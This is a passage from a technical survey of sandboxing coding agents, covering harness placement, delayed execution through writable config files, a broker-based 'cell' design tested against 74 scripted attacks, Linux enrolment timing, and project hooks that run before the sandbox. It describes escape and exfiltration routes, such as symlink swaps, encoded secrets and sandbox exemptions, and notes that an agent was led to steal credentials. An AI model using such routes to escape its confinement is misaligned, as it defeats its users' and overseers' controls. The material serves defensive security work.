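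Running the harness outside the sandbox also has practical advantages. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes agents whose harness shares a container with the files it works on. The model can't begin until the container starts, and if the container fails, the work is lost. Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, runs the harness separately and keeps a log of the session, so the session can survive the loss of a container. According to Chase, developers can also update the harness without rebuilding the container, run several sandboxes in parallel, and pay for a sandbox only while it is running code. However, every command has to cross a network, and the delay adds up when an agent runs many short commands.

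Anthropic changed the design of Claude Cowork for similar reasons. The first version ran the harness inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic explained in May 2026 that any failure while the virtual machine was starting made the whole product unusable. Its engineers moved the harness out and left code execution inside, so the agent could still respond and help diagnose the fault. They judged the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limited which files and network addresses code run by the agent could reach.

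Anthropic also moved the local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, though that reasoning does not apply to them. They had been hard to audit inside the machine and had broken when it was updated, and some needed programs that ran only on the host. They now have the same access as ordinary installed software, and Anthropic lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

Rivet's *Run Your Harness Outside the Sandbox* (2026) claims that the industry is moving toward this design for mature projects. It says OpenAI, Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and Amp released platforms with the harness outside the sandbox within a few months. Rivet is a vendor arguing for the design, so its account of the trend needs independent support. The design may also suit a developer's laptop less well than a company's server, because on a laptop the harness can reach personal files and keys.

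Developers can also use external sandboxes with agents that run on their own machines. In November 2026, Willison announced three sandbox servers, built with the research lab Prime Radiant, that share one local interface. Users can configure the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi to send code to these servers. This protects the host only if the harness sends all code to the sandbox. If the harness keeps its ordinary shell tool, commands sent through that tool still run on the host.

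### The case for enclosing the harness

A harness that runs outside the sandbox can make exceptions to the sandbox's restrictions, as Claude Code's does when it retries a failed command. Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected prompt or a click from a tired user can be enough to get an exception. In Cowork's original design, no process outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant one.

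Running the whole agent in a sandbox also limits the damage from faults in the harness and from the helper programs it starts. A hook or MCP server inside a container can reach only what the container permits, even if its author was careless or malicious. For this reason, Anthropic tells users who turn off Claude Code's approval prompts to run the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime. It does not consider the per-command sandbox enough on its own for fully unattended sessions.

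A proxy can keep credentials outside the sandbox even when the harness runs inside it, which weakens the argument about credentials. Claude Code's cloud sessions, for example, run the entire agent in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the agent uses Git there without holding the user's GitHub token. Git authenticates to a proxy with a limited-scope credential. The proxy checks the credential and the request, including whether a push goes to the configured branch, and then attaches the real token.

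Besides requiring setup, enclosing an agent in a virtual machine hides it from the security software that many companies run on employees' computers. When companies asked about this, Anthropic offered event logs that administrators can retrieve afterwards, but acknowledged that the logs are no substitute for live monitoring.

Whether to run the harness inside the sandbox depends largely on how far the user trusts it. Wang and Zheng, whose sandbox confines agent code on Linux, trust the harness, while Commey assumes that an attacker controls it. Commey's assumption is safer for a developer who opens unfamiliar projects on a laptop, because the harness reads files from those projects and may start programs that the projects specify. The case for leaving the harness outside is stronger on a server that holds no personal files and loads no settings from the project.

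### Files that run after the sandbox has closed

None of the three placements prevents delayed execution, in which an agent writes a file that the sandbox allows it to write and a program outside the sandbox runs it later. Suppose an agent changes a file that defines tasks for the developer's editor. The sandbox permits the write, and the task doesn't run during the session. When the developer next opens the project, the editor runs the task with the developer's full permissions.

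This gap exists wherever a confined process can write a file that a less confined program will treat as instructions. That program may be an editor, a version-control tool, a build system, or the harness at its next launch. Commey cites seven sandbox escapes that Pillar Security published in July 2026. Most left the sandbox intact and relied on a tool outside it to execute a file from the workspace.

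The delay can be very short. Claude Code users can exempt commands from the sandbox, and an exemption may cover a script the agent is allowed to edit. Anthropic warns that the agent can then write the script and run it outside the sandbox in the same session. A narrower exemption leaves the agent fewer files to use this way.

The most direct remedy is to protect files that other tools run or read as configuration. Claude Code's sandbox does this for its own settings, editor configuration and Git hooks. Its October 2026 documentation also lists protection for files that would make Git treat the working directory itself as a repository. On Linux, the sandbox deletes some of these files if they appear while a command is running.

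Protection also depends on when the software decides which paths to protect. On macOS, the sandbox runtime checks each write as it happens, so its built-in rules cover repositories that the agent creates during the session. On Linux, according to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, the runtime lists the protected paths once, at launch. The list reliably covers the top level of the project and includes what a limited search finds below that, but it misses anything created later, such as a newly cloned repository. Users also have to protect some of Claude Code's configuration themselves. Otherwise, a session inside the sandbox could add a hook that runs outside it the next time they start Claude Code normally.

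Some tools recognise a directory by the files in it, so a rule based on the directory's usual name can miss the same content under another name. Commey therefore writes rules for the files that make such a directory executable. The rules also ignore case, since macOS normally treats names that differ only in case as the same file. But someone still has to list every kind of file that matters, and a tool with its own conventions isn't covered until someone adds a rule for it.

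Another remedy is to review executable configuration before anything outside the sandbox uses it. Anthropic advises users to follow an unattended session by checking the paths they left writable and, on Linux, anything the session created. An external sandbox that works on a copy of the workspace, as Ghosh's does, makes this review easier to enforce. If the sandbox writes directly to the workspace, a code editor may act on a changed file before anyone has reviewed it.

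Path rules cannot protect ordinary source code (see the previous section), so Commey leaves changes to build files and tests to human review. Developers can reduce the damage from a missed change by running their own builds and tests in a sandbox.

### Zero-Trust Agent Cells

Commey's Zero-Trust Agent Cells, published in October 2026, encloses the harness and also deals with delayed execution. It runs the agent in a "cell", a macOS sandbox from which the agent cannot open workspace files, connect to the network or start another program. The agent can load its own software, read its private key and connect to one local socket, where a separate program called the broker listens and carries out permitted requests. The connection to the model also passes through the broker.

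The design addresses a recurring fault, in which software approves a name and a later step acts on a different object. The symbolic link that misled the six assistants is an example. For each request, the broker follows these steps:

1. It checks the request's signature, because other programs running under the user's account can also connect to the socket.
2. It finds the object that the request would affect. For a file, it follows any links and records the number by which the file system identifies the file.
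3. It applies the policy to that object. The policy allows the request, refuses it or requires approval.
4. If the request needs approval, it shows a human reviewer the real object. A request to read `config.txt` appears as a request to read `.env` if the first name is a link to the second.
5. It writes a log entry, performs the operation and logs the result. Before returning a file's contents, it checks that it has opened the file it approved.

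An approval works once, expires after ten minutes, and applies only to the agent, request and object that the reviewer saw. When the agent asks to run a program, the broker generates another sandbox from the same file rules and starts the program there. The program can read and write most of the workspace but cannot use the network or start other programs. This sandbox blocks any file operation that would need a reviewer's approval, because a running program cannot request approval.

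Commey tested the system with 74 scripted attacks in seven categories and checked after each one for the attacker's intended effect, such as a stolen value in a server's log or a changed file outside the workspace. For delayed execution, the test usually ran a tool on the planted files after the attack, as a developer would. The table gives the number of successful attacks and, for the cells, the number held for a reviewer.

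| Category | Attacks | Succeeded against tool allowlist | Succeeded against allowlist and command sandbox | Succeeded against cells | Held by cells for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Program execution | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Delayed execution | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Request protocol | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
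| Direct action by the agent process | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

Both attacks that succeeded against the cells sent a secret to a permitted host. The broker searches outgoing requests for known patterns, but one attack encoded the secret and the other split it across two requests.

The ten direct attacks are the most relevant evidence on where to put the harness. All ten succeeded when Commey kept the broker but removed the cell. The agent process could then read a private key, edit the record of approvals and start a shell without going through the broker. A broker therefore offers little protection against a compromised harness that can bypass it. The test didn't measure how often attackers compromise a harness, because it gave them control from the start.

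Commey built both the system and the test set, and the comparison probably favors the cells. Eleven of the attacks target signed requests and approvals, and all eleven succeeded against the simpler setups, which had no approval step. Of the other 63 attacks, 45 succeeded against the command sandbox. That sandbox only approximated deployed products and had no protected paths inside the workspace. Claude Code had such paths, according to its October 2026 documentation, and they would probably have stopped some of the delayed-execution attacks.

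Building the tests and reviewing the code also exposed eight flaws in Commey's system, seven of which were the name-and-object fault it was designed to prevent. In one, an approval to read a harmless file remained valid after the agent changed a link to point to a secret. Commey fixed all eight before the final evaluation, so the result of two successes in 74 comes partly from attacks that helped shape the defence. Commey acknowledges that extending the tests kept revealing new variants.

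The 14 attacks held for review count as contained only because the simulated reviewer did not act on them. If a reviewer approved all of them, up to 16 of the 74 attacks could succeed. The prompts name the real object, which makes an informed refusal easier, but Commey did not study how accurately people answer them.

The cells completed 43 of 46 harmless operations, with eight approval prompts, and completed four of seven workflows. Both simpler setups completed all of both. The failed workflows involved creating a Python virtual environment, running a build that starts other programs, and using `git commit -a`, which commits all changes to tracked files. A request that did no work took a median of 4.0 milliseconds, and the programs Commey timed took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with the system than without it.

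For most developers, the ban on starting other programs would be a bigger obstacle than the delay. The evaluation used one small Python project and a scripted client instead of a working coding agent. Larger projects often depend on builds that start many processes, and the current system would block those builds. Lifting the ban safely would require the broker to end every descendant process of a program when the request finishes. Linux control groups can do this, but Commey has not built a Linux version.

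## How and when does a process come under confinement?

A sandbox confines a process only once some event brings the process inside its boundary. This can happen before the program runs its first instruction, or long after it has opened files and started other processes. The table compares six methods available on Linux. A daemon is a program that runs in the background.

| Method | Possible unconfined interval | Who must cooperate | If the enrolling program is missing or down |
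|---|---|---|---|
| A child process restricts itself, then executes the target | Before the restriction, while the child still runs the launcher's code | The launcher's developer | No separate service to fail; if the kernel lacks the feature, the launcher can stop or continue |
| A launcher builds the sandbox and starts the target in it | During set-up, before the target runs | Whoever starts the agent | The agent doesn't start, unless someone starts it without the launcher |
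| A container runtime separates "create" from "start" | During set-up hooks; longer if a policy tool learns of the container late | The runtime and any policy tool | No runtime, no container; if only the policy tool is down, the outcome depends on a setting |
| A parent creates a process directly in a control group | None for that group's limits | The parent process | The process doesn't start |
| A daemon finds a running process and moves it | From the process's start until the move | The daemon | The process stays unconfined |
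| The kernel recognises a program when it executes | Before an administrator loads the policy | The administrator | Rules already in the kernel can stay in force |

### A child process restricts itself

A process can use Landlock to restrict itself but not to restrict another process that is already running. A launcher that uses Landlock normally goes through these steps:

1. The launcher forks. The child runs the launcher's code and has all of the launcher's access.
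2. The child lists the kinds of action it will restrict, such as writing files or opening TCP connections. It then adds rules that permit some of those actions for particular directories or ports.
3. It sets an attribute called `no_new_privs`, so that it can't gain privileges by executing a program that runs with another account's rights.
4. It makes a system call that applies the rules to itself.
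5. It executes the target program, which is under the rules from its first instruction.

The child is unconfined until step 4, but it runs only the launcher's code until step 5. The interval is harmless if that code is trustworthy and doesn't act on anything from the project.

Landlock rules apply to a thread, one of the strands of execution within a process. A process with several threads could therefore restrict one and leave the others unrestricted. Version 8 of Landlock added a flag that applies the rules to all of a process's threads, according to Salaün's documentation of October 2026. This problem does not arise in a newly forked child process, because it has only one thread.

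The launcher must also handle kernels that don't support Landlock. It can refuse to run the target (fail closed) or run it without the sandbox (fail open). Salaün's sample code prints a message and continues if Landlock is missing, but returns an error if the kernel rejects the rules.

Salaün's advice to apply whatever limits the kernel supports suits a program that restricts itself to limit the damage from its own bugs, since some protection is better than none. It is less suitable for a coding agent when the user has turned off approval prompts on the assumption that a sandbox is in place, because failing closed is safer for that user.

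### A launcher builds the sandbox first

A launcher can also create new namespaces for the target before starting it. On Linux, it can do this with the system call `clone`, a more flexible form of fork. According to the manual page distributed by Arch Linux, `clone` can place a child in new namespaces as it creates it, so the child never runs in the parent's namespaces. The new namespaces still need setting up before the target can use them. The caller also chooses whether parent and child share one table of open files.

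ai-jail, an open-source launcher for coding agents, combines this method with self-restriction. On Linux, version 1.18.1 runs the agent inside bubblewrap and adds Landlock rules, a seccomp filter and resource limits. On macOS, it uses `sandbox-exec`, a command that starts a program under a Seatbelt profile. Its documentation describes the result as a useful layer but recommends a disposable virtual machine for hostile code.

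A launcher such as `ai-jail` confines an agent only when the agent is started through it. Typing `ai-jail claude` starts Claude Code inside the sandbox, but typing `claude` alone starts it unconfined. An editor extension or scheduled task that starts the agent directly also bypasses the launcher. An administrator can make the launcher the default command, but a program can still run the agent without the sandbox by calling it at its real location.

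Confining a process from the start also doesn't guarantee that it starts with only the access it needs. ai-jail's older version 0.9.1 confined the agent from its first instruction, but its documentation warned that the agent inherited the shell's environment variables, including any tokens in them.

### "Create" and "start" in containers

A container runtime sets up a container's namespaces, files and limits, then runs a program in it. The Open Container Initiative's *Runtime and Lifecycle*, part of an industry specification for these runtimes, separates the two jobs:

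1. The "create" command builds the environment that the configuration describes. The runtime must not run the user's program yet.
2. The runtime runs hooks, which here are extra programs that other tools can attach to this stage.
3. The "start" command runs a last set of hooks inside the container, then the user's program.

The specification requires a runtime that can't apply a setting to report an error and not create the container. Changes to the configuration file after "create" have no effect on that container, so a later edit can't weaken its confinement.

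The widely used runtime runc has separate "create" and "start" commands. The containerd Book's *runc Lifecycle* explains that "create" sets up the namespaces, mounts and control groups, then stops just before the exec that would load the user's program. "Start" lets that exec proceed. Between the two commands, a supervising program can inspect the environment or attach further rules before the user's program runs.

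Hooks can run before the sandbox is complete. According to a proposed change to the Open Container Initiative's specification, the runtime may not have set up control groups or applied labels for SELinux and AppArmor, two Linux security modules, when a creation hook runs. A hook that identifies a container by its control group could therefore look for that group before it exists. Google's *run_oci*, a runtime for ChromeOS, runs some hooks after preparing the container's mounts but before switching to the container's root directory. It needs them because the location of some files, such as a user's encrypted home directory, isn't fixed in advance. Anyone who adds code to these hooks has to trust that code as much as the runtime.

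Software can also run a hook at a different time than the specification requires. Version 1.0 of the specification required "prestart" hooks to run during "start", but runc ran them during "create". The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Runtime Spec v1.1* (2023) changed the text to match runc. A developer who relied on the earlier text could have written a hook that ran before the settings it needed were in place.

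A separate policy tool can introduce a longer delay. Tetragon is a security tool that monitors containers and enforces rules on them in the kernel. In a Kubernetes cluster, it can learn about new containers from the cluster's central server. *Runtime Hooks*, an undated page of Tetragon's documentation, warns that this can delay when a policy takes effect, which is a problem if the policy is meant to block actions. Tetragon can instead use a runtime hook that contacts its daemon and sets up the necessary state before the container starts.

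The hook closes the interval but makes the container depend on the daemon. If the hook can't reach the daemon, an administrator's setting determines whether it reports failure or success. If it reports failure, the runtime stops the container, under the specification. If it reports success, the container runs without the state that the policy needs. The runtime also has to support the hook. Tetragon's *Configure Runtime Hooks* says that containerd, a program that manages containers and calls runtimes such as runc, enables the required interface by default from version 2.0, but that an administrator has to turn it on in version 1.7.

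### Starting in a control group or moving there later

Control groups cap resource use, and other security tools can also use them to identify processes. The moment when a process joins a group therefore affects more than its resource limits.

Service managers used to create a process in their own control group (cgroup) and then move it, so it was briefly in the wrong one. Linux 5.7 added the `CLONE_INTO_CGROUP` option, which creates the process directly in the target group. Brauner (2020), in *[PATCH v2] clone.2*, presents this mainly as a way to make resource accounting more accurate, but it also puts the process under the target group's limits from the start.

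The same option can create a child in a frozen group, where it cannot run until someone unfreezes the group. A launcher could create the child frozen, finish attaching any rules that a tool can apply from outside, check them, and only then let the child run. A container supervisor uses the gap between "create" and "start" in much the same way.

Moving a process that is already running is less reliable. A daemon would have to do the following:

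1. Notice the process, by which time it may have been running for a while.
2. Write the process's number to a file that belongs to the target group. This moves all the threads of that process.
3. Find every child that the process had already started and move each one separately.
4. Check again for children that appeared during step 3.

The third step is necessary because moving a process does not move its existing descendants. Heo also notes that each write can move only one process, and that a process number can appear twice in a group's list if the system reuses the number while the list is being read. If a process keeps starting others, some of them can remain outside the new group while the daemon works.

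Freezing the old group first would help, but freezing takes time, and a process that forks during the operation can enter or leave the group. Killing the group is more dependable because the kernel has a single operation that ends every process in a group and its subgroups, and handles simultaneous forks correctly. If a coding agent has started outside its sandbox, ending the whole session and starting again is therefore usually easier than capturing every process in it.

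Heo recommends assigning a program to a group once, at start-up, and changing the group's limits later if necessary. He notes that moving a program to another group adds overhead, and that memory already charged to the old group stays charged there.

A daemon doesn't need the agent's cooperation, so it can enrol an old program whose developers never considered sandboxes. But if the daemon stops, new processes run without confinement, and the user may see no sign of it.

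### Recognising a program when it executes

The kernel can also confine a program as it loads. Linux Security Modules is a framework that lets extra code take part in the kernel's security checks. *bpfbox* (Findlay, Somayaji and Barrera, 2020) explains that SELinux, AppArmor and similar modules use it to limit a process's access according to the process's attributes. Such a module can choose those attributes when the process calls exec, based on the program's path or a label stored with the file. Some tools can also use the process's control group.

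An administrator has to write the policy, but neither the program nor the person starting it has to do anything. The restrictions can apply from the new program's first instruction. The main risk is a missing policy. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes & isolation*, a technical guide, notes that AppArmor doesn't confine processes if it is turned on without a profile loaded. Programs that start before the policy loads also have to be placed under it some other way.

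Recognizing an agent by path works only if the right program is at that path. If a user starts an agent by passing a script to an interpreter such as Node.js, the kernel executes the interpreter, so a rule for the script's path might never apply. A rule for the interpreter would also confine every other script it runs. A label or a control group can distinguish the agent more precisely, but someone has to label each new version of the program or make sure the agent starts in the right group.

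### What child processes inherit

Most confinement is practical for coding agents only because child processes inherit it, since nobody could write a rule for every compiler and helper program that a build might start. But the mechanisms differ in how firmly the inherited limits hold.

Landlock's limits hold firmly, since no descendant can remove them. If a process adds further layers, an action needs permission from every layer.

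A process can leave the control group it inherited if it has write access to the files that control the target group and the nearest group containing both the target and the current group. A launcher therefore has to withhold that access. Similarly, a process with enough privileges can create or join other namespaces. Version 12 of Landlock can restrict which types of namespace a process may acquire, according to Salaün's October 2026 documentation.

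A child process inherits its parent's access as well as its limits. A forked child starts with a copy of its parent's memory and the same open files. An exec replaces that memory but, according to AI Engineer, normally keeps files open unless they are marked "close-on-exec", which tells the kernel to close them at that point. A launcher can therefore hold a password in its own memory without passing it to the target, as long as it doesn't also leave the password in an environment variable or an open file.

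A process inherits confinement from its parent, which may not be the program that requested the process. For example, some build tools leave a server running in the background to make later builds faster. If a developer started that server outside the sandbox, a sandboxed command may be able to send it work. Any process the server starts for that work inherits the server's access and none of the command's limits. Blocking the connection, or starting a separate server inside the sandbox, prevents this.

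### What late enrolment does not undo

Sandbox rules generally apply to future actions, so a process that is confined late may keep access it could no longer obtain.

Open files are the clearest case, as in the earlier example of a program that can keep reading its credentials. Linux checks most file permissions when a program opens a file, not at each read or write. Landlock also determines at that moment whether the program can shorten the file or send special commands to a device. A process can therefore have the same file open twice with different rights if it opened the file once before enrolment and once after.

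Landlock's TCP rules also don't affect connections that already exist, because they only control whether a program may make a connection or claim a local port. A hostile program that connected to an attacker's server before enrolment may not need another connection. Similarly, Landlock's limits on abstract Unix sockets block new connections to processes outside the sandbox, but Salaün notes that a program can keep sending through a socket it connected earlier.

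When a process restricts itself with Landlock, or a daemon moves it to another control group, the new limits don't apply to child processes it has already started. A helper that an agent started before then can run for the rest of the session with the user's full access.

Confinement also doesn't undo the effects of a process's earlier actions or erase secrets from its memory. Restarting the agent inside a sandbox protects only what the agent hasn't already exposed, so the user needs to replace any credential that a process may have read before enrolment.

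Access that a process keeps from before its confinement can easily undermine the boundary. The older Unix call `chroot` changes the directory that a process treats as the root of the file system, but it doesn't change the process's current directory or close its open files, so AI Engineer warns that it is not a complete sandbox. In Capsicum, a confinement system that researchers presented in 2010, entering the restricted mode didn't remove access the program already had either. Its prototype therefore closed all open files except those the program had deliberately kept, and cleared other leftover state.

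Even a launcher that confines its target on time can leave something open by mistake. AI Engineer describes a 2024 security notice about runc, in which leaked open files and poor checks on the working directory could give a process in a container access to the host's files. The program was confined from the start, but the runtime handed over things it should have kept back. A launcher should therefore close everything by default and pass on only the files and connections that the target needs.

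### Meta's BpfJailer

Meta has used several of these enrolment methods in one system and has changed which one it prefers. In *BpfJailer*, a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference on 11 December 2025, Wisehart (2025) explained that Meta had to run untrusted AI workloads on the same network as sensitive services. Meta first used the system to confine virtual machines that ran AI-generated code. Later uses included confining AI agents, which need to do most ordinary development work. In *Kernel-Resident Regex and Jails*, another Meta talk that day, Ngai (2025) described controls for such agents on developers' workstations, in temporary batch jobs and in build pipelines.

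BpfJailer uses eBPF, a Linux technology that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel after an automatic safety check. BpfJailer runs its programs at the checkpoints that Linux Security Modules provides. Meta considered existing options first, but Wisehart said that SELinux was too slow and that AppArmor and Landlock lacked necessary features. Landlock also required every process to enrol itself.

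BpfJailer keeps a record in the kernel for each process it confines. When a confined process creates a child, BpfJailer copies the record to the child, so enrolling one process covers everything it starts afterwards. Meta calls a group of tracked processes a pod and assigns each pod a role, which is a set of rules. BpfJailer supports 10,000 pods at once and has no fixed limit on the number of processes in them.

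The original enrolment method was voluntary. A program contacted the BpfJailer service through a Unix socket and requested confinement. Meta built this into its container scheduler, the system that decides where containers run. For a virtual machine, the steps were:

1. A small managing program forks.
2. The child runs a BpfJailer client, which enrols itself.
3. The client executes crosvm, the program that runs the virtual machine.
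4. Crosvm and any processes it starts inherit the restrictions.

With this order, crosvm never runs unconfined, because it can't start until the client has finished. The virtual machine also can't start if the BpfJailer service is down, which Wisehart listed as a drawback. Meta did not synchronise the system that started host services with the one that started containers, so a container might need BpfJailer before it was available.

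Meta found socket enrolment too brittle for wider use. Each program had to be modified or wrapped to enrol this way, and it was sometimes difficult or impossible to make open-source or older programs call BpfJailer's interface. Socket enrolment also added friction and delay for some applications.

Meta therefore added three involuntary methods, none of which requires a change to the program. BpfJailer can recognise a process by its program's path, its control group's path, or an extended attribute, which is a label stored with the program's file. At the time of the talk, most of Meta's infrastructure still used the socket mode, which Meta was working to eliminate. More recent deployments usually ran BpfJailer as an ordinary system service or as part of the software that starts the machine.

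Involuntary enrolment is also limited because an eBPF program can block an action but can't place a process in a different mount namespace. Meta needs mount namespaces to give confined agents their own certificates and certain other files, so the agent's start-up still has to include a step that sets up the namespace. Wisehart said that adding such a step can be much harder than recognising a process from the kernel, and proposed a new kernel feature that would let eBPF redirect a request to open a file. He also warned that agents with broad privileges could learn to escape a namespace.

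BpfJailer can stack up to four policies on one process. For example, users of a development server can have one policy, and the agents they run can have a second on top of it. Similarly, a container can have one policy and the program inside it a stricter one. Unlike a new Landlock layer, a BpfJailer layer can grant an exception to a particular process. Exceptions make the system easier to fit to existing software, but an administrator then has to read all the layers together to know what a process can do.

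For its most sensitive machines, Meta installs BpfJailer during boot. A small program loads the rules into the kernel before the machine switches to its normal file system, and then exits. Nobody can remove or upgrade the rules without restarting the machine. The rules are in force before a policy service could have started, and there is no service to attack. But with no service running to answer requests, processes can't enrol through a socket and have to use one of the other methods.

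BpfJailer is installed at boot as part of a defence against attackers with full administrator rights. Other computers connect to the machine only if its start-up software passes an integrity check, which is evidence that BpfJailer started. BpfJailer then blocks changes to its own rules and the loading of new kernel modules. Most developers don't need this much protection on a laptop, but loading the rules before a user can sign in is useful there too. The rules are then already in force for any agent the user starts, provided that they can identify it.

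This account comes from Meta's own engineers and includes no independent test of whether any processes escape enrolment. Their evidence that the socket method is brittle is stronger than a general claim of security would be, because they are reporting a problem in Meta's own design. Meta planned to open-source the main components in 2026.

### Browsers and the ordering rule

Confinement can sometimes begin after a process has started running. Web browsers, for example, isolate the processes that run web pages' JavaScript, as Findlay and colleagues note. In a common design, such a process has extra rights while it loads its libraries, opens the resources it needs and connects to the main browser process. It gives up those rights before it receives any content from a page.

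The early access is acceptable because the process has run only code from the browser's developer, and no web page can influence it yet. If the process started with only its final rights, it might not be able to load what it needs.

The original form of seccomp suits the same approach. A process in this mode can do little except read and write files that are already open, respond to signals and exit, so it has to open everything it needs beforehand. Access that survives enrolment is a weakness when it is accidental, but here the developer chooses it and keeps it small.

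For a coding agent, this leads to a rule about order. Confinement must be in force before the process receives its first untrusted input or carries out its first agent action, whichever comes earlier. An agent action is anything a process does because the model requested it. If C is the time when confinement takes effect, U the time of the first untrusted input and A the time of the first agent action, the rule is:

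C < min(U, A)

Until U or A occurs, the process's behaviour depends only on its own code and trusted input, so an attacker cannot direct its extra access and the model cannot misuse it by mistake. After either event, anything the process can reach is at risk.

The rule applies only if the program's own code is trustworthy. A harness from a known vendor may meet this condition, but a project's test suite does not, because its code is untrusted input. For the test suite, U is the moment it starts, so its sandbox has to be ready before then. This is why a per-command sandbox has to cover a command from its first instruction, while a whole-process sandbox can sometimes let the harness prepare briefly before confinement begins.

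The harness also shouldn't keep anything unnecessary from the period before it restricts itself. If it reads a credential, starts a helper program and then restricts itself, it has followed the rule about order as long as the first two steps didn't involve untrusted input. But the credential is still in its memory and the helper is still unconfined, and an attacker may be able to exploit both through hostile text that arrives later. The harness should close unnecessary files and connections, avoid reading secrets that it can leave to a proxy, and start its helpers only after enrolment.

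Before confinement, a harness could load its own libraries and read settings that only the user or an administrator can change. It would need to be confined before it opened the project's instruction files or started an MCP server that the project specifies. It is also safer to finish confining the harness before it accepts the user's first prompt, because people paste text from other sources into prompts. In the Anthropic exercise, for example, a colleague's setup instructions led Claude Code to steal credentials.

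A launcher that confines the harness from its first instruction is easier to check than a harness that confines itself partway through start-up. For the launcher, a reviewer can look at the launch command and the policy. If the harness confines itself, the reviewer also has to establish that no code reads from the project before confinement begins, and has to repeat this check for each new version, because an update could load the project's settings before that point without any change to the sandbox.

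## What can run before the sandbox is in force?

Before the model requests its first command, a coding agent's harness reads settings, starts helper programs and inspects the project. If the project came from someone else, some of these steps can run that person's code, and a sandbox that begins with the first command does not limit them. Hosted agents have a similar early period, when a script prepares the machine.

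### The timeline of a local session

Suppose a developer downloads an unfamiliar repository and starts a coding agent in its directory, and the agent has a per-command sandbox. The order of events in the diagram is unsafe because the harness acts on the project's files before asking whether the user trusts the project.

```
1. Harness starts                            vendor's code
2. Harness reads the project's settings      untrusted data
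3. Hooks and MCP servers start               project's code can run
4. Harness gathers version-control context   project's code can run
5. User answers the trust question
6. User types the first prompt
7. First command starts in its sandbox       project's code can run, confined
```

In step 1, the harness needs only its own code and the user's or administrator's settings. Claude Code also checks at start-up whether the programs its sandbox depends on are present, according to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation.

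Project settings can name programs for the harness to run. A hook entry contains a command, and a local MCP server entry names the program that runs as the server. When these programs start varies between tools. Vaughan (2026) explains in the blog post *Before the First Prompt* that Codex starts a trusted project's MCP servers immediately, but first runs the project's hooks when the model makes a tool call.

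In step 4, a harness typically runs Git to get the current branch and any uncommitted changes. Git is a trusted program, but it reads configuration from the repository, and that configuration can name other programs for Git to run. Such a harness therefore has to control which configuration Git uses.

According to *Agent approvals & security*, an undated page of OpenAI's Codex documentation, Codex also recommends write access to the workspace if the folder is under version control and read-only access if it isn't. Version control makes an agent's edits easier to undo, but it isn't evidence that the code is safe, since a repository downloaded from a stranger would get the same recommendation of write access.

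The model takes no part in steps 1 to 5, so better training against prompt injection can't prevent harm there. Approval prompts for commands don't help either, since the harness starts these programs itself.

### Why a per-command sandbox misses the early steps

The harness creates a separate sandbox for each command when the model issues it. Hooks, MCP servers and the harness's own Git commands start outside these sandboxes. An MCP server that starts in step 3 usually keeps the user's full permissions for the whole session.

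The harness should be confined before it reads the project's settings in step 2, according to the ordering rule from the previous section. The per-command sandbox starts in step 7, which is early enough for the command it encloses but too late for the harness or its helpers.

Project settings can also weaken the sandbox before it starts, so a command that is sandboxed from its first instruction may still run under looser rules. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, a repository's settings can turn on some options that loosen Claude Code's sandbox, unless an administrator's settings prevent this. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could also re-enable retries outside the sandbox after the user had disabled them in their own settings.

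In 2025 and 2026, researchers found real tools that ran project code early. Three of these cases had been reported to Anthropic by January 2026. Datadog Security Labs described others in August 2026, in which the code ran after the user had trusted the project but before the first prompt.

### What a trust question can settle

A project trust question is a prompt for the user to decide whether the harness may act on what a project supplies. According to Anthropic's security documentation of November 2026, Claude Code shows this prompt when the user starts an interactive session in a folder they haven't yet trusted. MCP servers that the project lists have a separate approval prompt, though some sessions skip it. Once the user trusts a folder, that trust normally carries over to later sessions, but trust in the home directory lasts only for the current session.

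The user has to answer before the agent can help them examine the project. Someone who opened the repository to find out whether it was safe has little basis for deciding, and may agree simply because they meant to use the agent. They can read the project's settings on its hosting site first, but they would need to know which files matter.

A saved answer can also go out of date. The security company Mindgard's article *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* points out that in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, trust in a folder extends to later changes in it. Mindgard says the vendors confirmed that they intend this. It spares users a question after every update, and people tend to stop reading a question they see daily. But someone who trusted a project a year ago may know nothing about its newest contributor.

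Tying the approval to the content is more precise. According to Vaughan, Codex has since version 0.129.0 computed a hash of each hook's definition, a short fingerprint that changes when the definition does. Codex skips the hook until the user has reviewed that exact definition. But if the definition only names a script, someone could change the script without changing the definition. Preventing this would require hashing the script too, or keeping it somewhere the project can't modify.

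In an unattended session, nobody is present to say whether to trust a project. Claude Code turns off trust verification when it runs non-interactively with the `-p` option, according to Anthropic's August 2026 documentation. Whoever sets up a build pipeline this way in effect trusts every project that passes through it. This may be reasonable for a company's own code, but it is much riskier if the pipeline also handles contributions from strangers.

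### Three ways to close the interval

Vendors can keep project settings from causing harm before the sandbox is in force by delaying their use, ignoring the dangerous ones, or confining the harness before it reads any of them.

Anthropic took the first approach after the reports about Claude Code. In each case, it made the harness wait until the user had trusted the project before parsing or executing its configuration. Delaying parsing matters because a hostile file could exploit flaws in the parser. Anthropic advises developers of similar tools to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and accepting local connections the way they treat requests from the internet.

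This fix moves the trust question from step 5 of the timeline to just after step 1. It protects a user who declines, but if the user agrees, the project's hooks and servers start with the same authority as before.

The second approach is to ignore executable configuration. According to Vaughan, Codex ignores an untrusted project's configuration files, hooks and MCP servers. OpenAI says Codex may also start with read-only access until the user trusts the directory. The user can therefore decline to trust the project and still ask the agent questions about the code, so they have one less reason to agree too quickly.

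Claude Code refuses some settings from a repository even after the user has trusted it. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, project settings cannot turn off file isolation, permit Apple Events or authorise the proxy to send out a real credential. When an administrator requires the sandbox, Claude Code from version 2.1.285 also ignores repository settings that would loosen it, such as a list of commands to run outside the sandbox. It still accepts repository rules that deny access.

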